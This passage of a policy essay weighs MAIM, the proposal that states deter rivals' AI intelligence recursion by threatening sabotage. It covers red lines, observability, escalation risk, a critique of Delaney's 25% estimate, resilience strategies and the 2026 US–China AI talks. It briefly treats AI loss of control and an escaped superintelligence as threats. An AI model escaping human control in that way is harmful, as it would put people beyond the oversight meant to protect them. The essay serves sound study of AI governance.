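On 5 December, OpenAI and Anthropic said in a joint statement that their researchers had independently found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat and did not affect newer standards designed to withstand quantum computers. The companies did not announce a pause in the statement, but the White House promoted it, and Clayton called cooperation between the companies and the government essential to national security.

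If the Reuters account is right, three of the most powerful AI companies stopped a promising line of research because the government asked them to. This supports the view in Superintelligence Strategy that states will decide the course of AI takeoff. However, the government learned about the progress from the companies, so its power depended partly on their candour. Encryption is also an unusually easy case, because the NSA has specialised in it for decades and its officials did not need a theory of superintelligence to see the danger. A company on the verge of an intelligence recursion might be less forthcoming, and officials might not know what to ask it to stop.

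The request was close to a pure veto, since the companies remained free to choose what else to build. Rules that the NSA is now considering would go further. Faisal reports that people in the AI industry would need security clearances for sensitive code-breaking work, and that the NSA would see any significant findings first. Controlling who did the research and who first saw the results would bring the government closer to directing it. Clearances for code-breaking alone would still affect far fewer researchers than the company-wide vetting that Hendrycks warned against in 2025.

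## Whether the threat of sabotage would restrain a rival state

The American government can ask American companies to stop a line of research. To stop a Chinese project it would have to rely on threats, as China would with an American one. In MIRI's critique of MAIM, David Abecassis draws on earlier research about deterrence to list seven conditions for such a threat to work:

1. The rival cannot take the unwanted action without crossing a red line.
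2. The state making the threat can monitor the red line.
3. It can communicate the red line clearly.
4. The rival believes it is able to carry out the threat.
5. The rival believes it is willing to.
6. The threatened harm outweighs what the rival hopes to gain.
7. The rival's decisions respond to costs and benefits.

Abecassis gives the example of the American effort to deter a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. The red line is the start of a large-scale attack, and the threat is possible military intervention and severe economic damage. An invasion would be hard to mistake for anything else, but progress towards superintelligence has no such obvious starting point. Abecassis considers this the main problem with MAIM.

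### Full autonomy as a red line

Hendrycks and colleagues favour an intelligence recursion as the red line. Abecassis objects that a government that waited for one would be reacting at the last possible moment, and that the recursion might move too fast to stop. Hendrycks and Khoja take "too fast" to mean days or weeks, and reply that in most projections superintelligence arrives months to years after a recursion starts.

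Nobody has run a recursion, so these projections are educated guesses. The speed matters partly because it determines how many steps of the escalation ladder a rival would have time for. A two-year recursion would leave time for spying, covert sabotage and negotiation. If it took six weeks, the rival might have time for only one attack and would have reason to make it severe.

Deterrence is also vulnerable to "salami slicing", in which a state moves towards a forbidden goal in steps too small to justify a response. Companies are approaching "fully autonomous" research gradually, which makes it a less clear threshold than it sounds. Anthropic estimated in September 2026, using ratings from its own models, that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Because people supervised this work, it counts as AI-assisted research under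 Hendrycks and Khoja's definition, and it would still count as that at 60% or 95% if people kept supervising.

Most of the danger could arrive before full autonomy does. Suppose AI-led work takes almost no time, people do the rest at their usual speed, and neither kind of work can get ahead of the other. When AI leads 26% of the work, research goes 1 ÷ 0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. At 90% it goes ten times as fast, which is the speedup that worries Hendrycks and colleagues, although people still lead a tenth of the work. At 99% it goes a hundred times as fast. This ignores the time experiments take, so real speedups would be smaller. But it suggests a company could stay on the permitted side of the line and still get much of the benefit of a recursion, and that a rival would see only modest acceleration until quite late.

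Governments could instead draw the line at the abilities that would make a recursion possible. Abecassis sees several difficulties with this. A model that is better at programming in general is also likely to be better at AI research, so the line would catch a great deal of ordinary development. A model's abilities can also grow considerably after training as its developers find better ways to use it. Developers cannot reliably predict what their next model will be able to do, and a foreign government would have to judge all this from a distance.

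Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence doesn't need precise red lines. American generals have indicated that they might respond with nuclear weapons to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure. They haven't specified how destructive it would have to be, and no rival seems willing to test the threshold. The law also constrains people with vague words such as "reasonable". Karl Mueller, a RAND researcher, gives some support to this view in Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025). He points out that an explicit red line lets an opponent safely go right up to it, when a vaguer threat might have kept the opponent further away.

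Ambiguity works better for some kinds of act than others, though. Everyone would notice a nationwide blackout, even if they disagreed about the right response. If the share of research led by AI rose from 60% to 70%, there would be no such distinct event, and a company might not know that it had provoked anyone. Hendrycks and Khoja concede that a threshold like "AGI" would be too vague to be useful. They expect governments to clarify their red lines through continuing talks and, if those fail, through early acts of sabotage.

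### What a rival can see

Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that governments would watch chips and datacenters, which are relatively easy to count, and overlook new algorithms, which can matter just as much. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that cost considerably less to develop than its leading American competitors, and senior American policymakers said it had surprised them.

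Either government could misjudge the other's AI work. The United States might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud computing service, conclude that it was trying to build superintelligence, and attack. Or it might miss a new model design and act too late. Arnold adds that each government could expect to be attacked if it seemed close to superintelligence, which would give both a reason to attack first.

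Arnold also thinks China has the easier job, because security at American companies is lax and Chinese AI companies have close ties to their government. If so, MAIM would restrain American projects more reliably than Chinese ones, which is awkward because Superintelligence Strategy recommends it to the United States. Chinese companies' habit of releasing their models openly partly offsets China's advantage.

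Hendrycks and colleagues hope that the threat of sabotage will persuade states to accept inspections. Abecassis calls this circular, since a government needs the inspections to know when to carry out the threat. The government could instead threaten something unrelated to dangerous AI, but Abecassis compares that to blackmail and expects states to resist it. The circularity is less serious if spies can already see enough to support an initial demand. Hendrycks believes they can at American companies, though the problem would get worse if those companies improved their security before inspections began.

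### Delay and denial

Even a government that saw a recursion coming might be unable to stop it. Developers track a model's performance closely during training and can go back to an earlier saved version if someone tampers with it. Physical damage is also hard to spread widely. Stuxnet, the computer worm that wrecked centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached, according to Abecassis. Someone attacking AI chips would face many kinds of hardware run by different operators, who could switch off the power when they noticed. In the tabletop exercises Abecassis has seen, American and Chinese players often sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed the projects but didn't stop them. Abecassis acknowledges that the sample is small.

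Missiles might not solve the problem. In March 2025 Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr responded to *Superintelligence Strategy* in a RAND commentary, *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage*. Mazarr restates their view in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*: neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. This is a strong argument against trying to destroy a rival's whole AI industry, but a state trying to interrupt one recursion might need to hit far fewer sites.

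Delay can be valuable too. If a state is three months behind, a six-month setback to the leader gives it time to catch up and removes the immediate danger of a monopoly. But *Against racing to AGI* points out that algorithms and hardware would keep improving during the delay, until developers no longer needed large datacenters to surpass today's best models. A reader commenting on Delaney's review of the debate gives the example of a training run that costs a billion dollars now, which would cost about $4 million in five years if efficiency improved threefold each year. Sabotage would then provide a delay of a few years, which is roughly what Hendrycks and Khoja want from it.

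### What the builder has to lose

The RAND commentary argues that a state loses about as much by giving up its AI programme as by having a rival destroy it. If so, the state may as well keep going and hope that the sabotage fails.

Hendrycks and Khoja have a good answer, because they want to threaten only especially risky methods. A government that held back from an intelligence recursion could keep the rest of its AI programme, while one that went ahead could lose datacenters it also used for ordinary work. But this works only if the government trusts its rival to leave the ordinary work alone.

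Abecassis doubts that the prospect of delay would be enough to deter a government that thought world domination was at stake. The saboteur might have to threaten assets unrelated to AI, which would shift its strategy from denial to punishment and make escalation more likely.

A monopoly on advanced AI may matter less than either side of this argument assumes. In another chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon argues that advanced AI would be unlikely to make a disarming nuclear first strike reliable, because the attacker could not test it realistically and the defender could use decoys, move its launchers unpredictably or smuggle bombs in by sea. A government that believed Fearon would expect to gain less from a monopoly, and its rivals would have less reason to sabotage its AI projects. Mueller warns, however, that leaders' beliefs about AI will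 affect their decisions more than its actual capabilities will.

Mueller is fairly optimistic about the last of the seven conditions. Leaders usually avoid what they recognise as a large risk of war, and most attempts at deterrence succeed. But desperate governments have started disastrous wars, as Japan did in 1941, and Mueller can imagine Chinese leaders feeling just as desperate if they were about to lose the race decisively.

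### Retaliation against the saboteur

A state could also deter its rivals from sabotage. Wildeford and Delaney note that the American nuclear posture review of 2018 allowed a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. Hendrycks and Khoja use essentially the same American threat to show that ambiguous deterrence works, but if it works, it also protects American datacenters. Their argument requires China to fear attacking the power grid but still be willing to attack an AI project. China might do both if it regards a recursion as a threat to its survival, so the argument depends heavily on how seriously Chinese leaders take superintelligence.

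Covert sabotage avoids some of this danger, since it is hard to retaliate against an unknown attacker, but Mueller observes that attacks small enough to hide may achieve less. Missile strikes could be more dangerous because, as Delaney notes, the United States apparently cannot tell a conventional strike by China's long-range missiles from a nuclear one.

Wildeford and Delaney compare MAIM with nuclear deterrence on seven features. They think MAIM lacks a clear red line, visible warning, reliable identification of the attacker and a shared understanding of the rules. They are unsure about the other three: whether a state could still retaliate after being attacked, whether its retaliation would succeed, and whether it could keep control of the technology. If MAIM works by preemption, identifying the attacker and surviving to retaliate matter little, but the sabotage still has to succeed and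 the other side has to expect it.

Mazarr thinks MAIM reverses the logic of mutual assured destruction. In his view, the Cold War never became a direct war because neither side could win by striking first, whereas MAIM requires both sides to be ready to strike first. The RAND commentary predicted a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", with each government studying the other's progress with near paranoia.

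Hendrycks and Khoja respond that racing towards superintelligence creates these dangers with or without MAIM, because poor intelligence and sudden breakthroughs would frighten governments. They add that agreed warnings and limited responses might keep governments from going straight to war. Their response is persuasive if the alternative to MAIM is an uncontrolled race, although *Against racing to AGI* reaches no conclusion on whether MAIM or such a race carries the higher risk of nuclear escalation. It is less persuasive against proposals to discourage preemption altogether.

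### Delaney's 25%

Delaney gets 25% by multiplying three probabilities: 70% that China will expect near-total disempowerment, 60% that it will then delay American AI development by at least six months, and 60% that the United States will then back down. By near-total disempowerment he means that the Communist Party loses power or China stops being a great power.

Delaney describes his 25% result as the chance that MAIM slows AI development by at least six months. By his own definitions, however, that delay happens at the second step, so its probability is 0.7 × 0.6, or 42%. The 25% is the chance that the United States also backs down. Neither figure includes the best outcome for MAIM, in which the United States expects sabotage and never races, so China has no need to attack. Delaney mentions this possibility but does not give it a probability.

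He calls the three steps "largely independent", but they affect each other, so multiplying their probabilities is valid only if each figure assumes that the earlier steps have happened. For example, a China determined enough to cause a six-month delay might also be more likely to make the United States back down. A later step can also affect an earlier one, since China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to escalate. If the chance of the United States backing down were 30% instead of 60%, the total would fall to about 13%. If China saw this coming and its chance of successful sabotage fell to 40%, the total would be about 8%.

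If China were certain to fear disempowerment, the total would rise to only 36%, and certainty about either of the other steps would raise it to only 42%. The reader who calculated the fall in training costs gives 90%, 95% and 70% for the three steps, for a total of about 60%. But the 95% covers any low-level sabotage, such as cyberattacks, whether or not it causes a six-month delay, so the two totals differ less than they seem to.

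### Earlier red lines or greater resilience

Abecassis would keep the threat of sabotage but use it much earlier, against the production of advanced chips or their concentration in large datacenters. Rivals can monitor these more easily than research methods, and an attack would come long before anyone had a superintelligence. But people would have to wait for some of the other benefits of advanced AI. A government that complied would also give up more than it would under a ban on recursion alone, which strengthens the RAND commentary's objection. And as training came to require less computing power, the permitted amount of computing capacity would have to shrink.

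Mazarr would replace the threat of sabotage with a strategy he calls Resilient Equilibrium, in which the United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. The United States would watch China's progress closely, keep up with it, and protect its own AI industry and society by dispersing facilities, strengthening cybersecurity and preparing for disasters. He expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps and unevenly across fields, so that no single moment gives one country a chance at complete domination.

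Frelinger and Mueller (2026) describe a similar RAND strategy in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. The United States would make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter rivals' AI-enabled weapons, so that it could avoid disaster however the technology developed. The strategy does not aim to win the race or slow it down.

Both resilience strategies conflict with MAIM, which depends on states leaving their AI projects vulnerable. Mueller adds that this would be difficult to arrange in the United States, where private companies own most of the facilities and many facilities duplicate each other. If progress is as gradual as Mazarr expects, a country can adapt to its rival's advances and has little need to sabotage them. But if a recursion can produce a sudden lead, hardened datacenters would make the recursion harder to stop. Resilience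 also protects less against a rival's loss of control, because a country prepared for hackers and pandemics may still be unprepared for an escaped superintelligence.

### The US–China talks of 2026

The United States and China held their first AI dialogue in September 2026, while President Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails, as Roytburg (2026) reports in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*. At a summit later that month, Trump and President Xi agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. It was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.

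The White House's version of the U.S.-China agreement referred to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", but "Super Intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general. According to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the Chinese government's version said "AI". Neither version, as quoted there, mentioned limits on development.

The two presidents met again in Shenzhen in November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side has explained how this will work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). The agreement concerns the use of AI in war, so a company could run an intelligence recursion without breaking it.

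The incident channel resembles one of the paper's proposals, since governments could use it to explain that a cyberattack was limited or to warn each other about a dangerous project. Otherwise neither state has publicly adopted anything like MAIM, either by announcing that it would disable a rival's recursion or by agreeing to inspections. Mazarr sees little sign that either government thinks in these terms. American officials assume that they are ahead and can stay there, while Chinese experts mostly expect a gradual competition in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model.

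Either government may be secretly preparing sabotage. But those preparations can deter a rival only if the rival suspects they exist and has some idea of what would trigger the sabotage.
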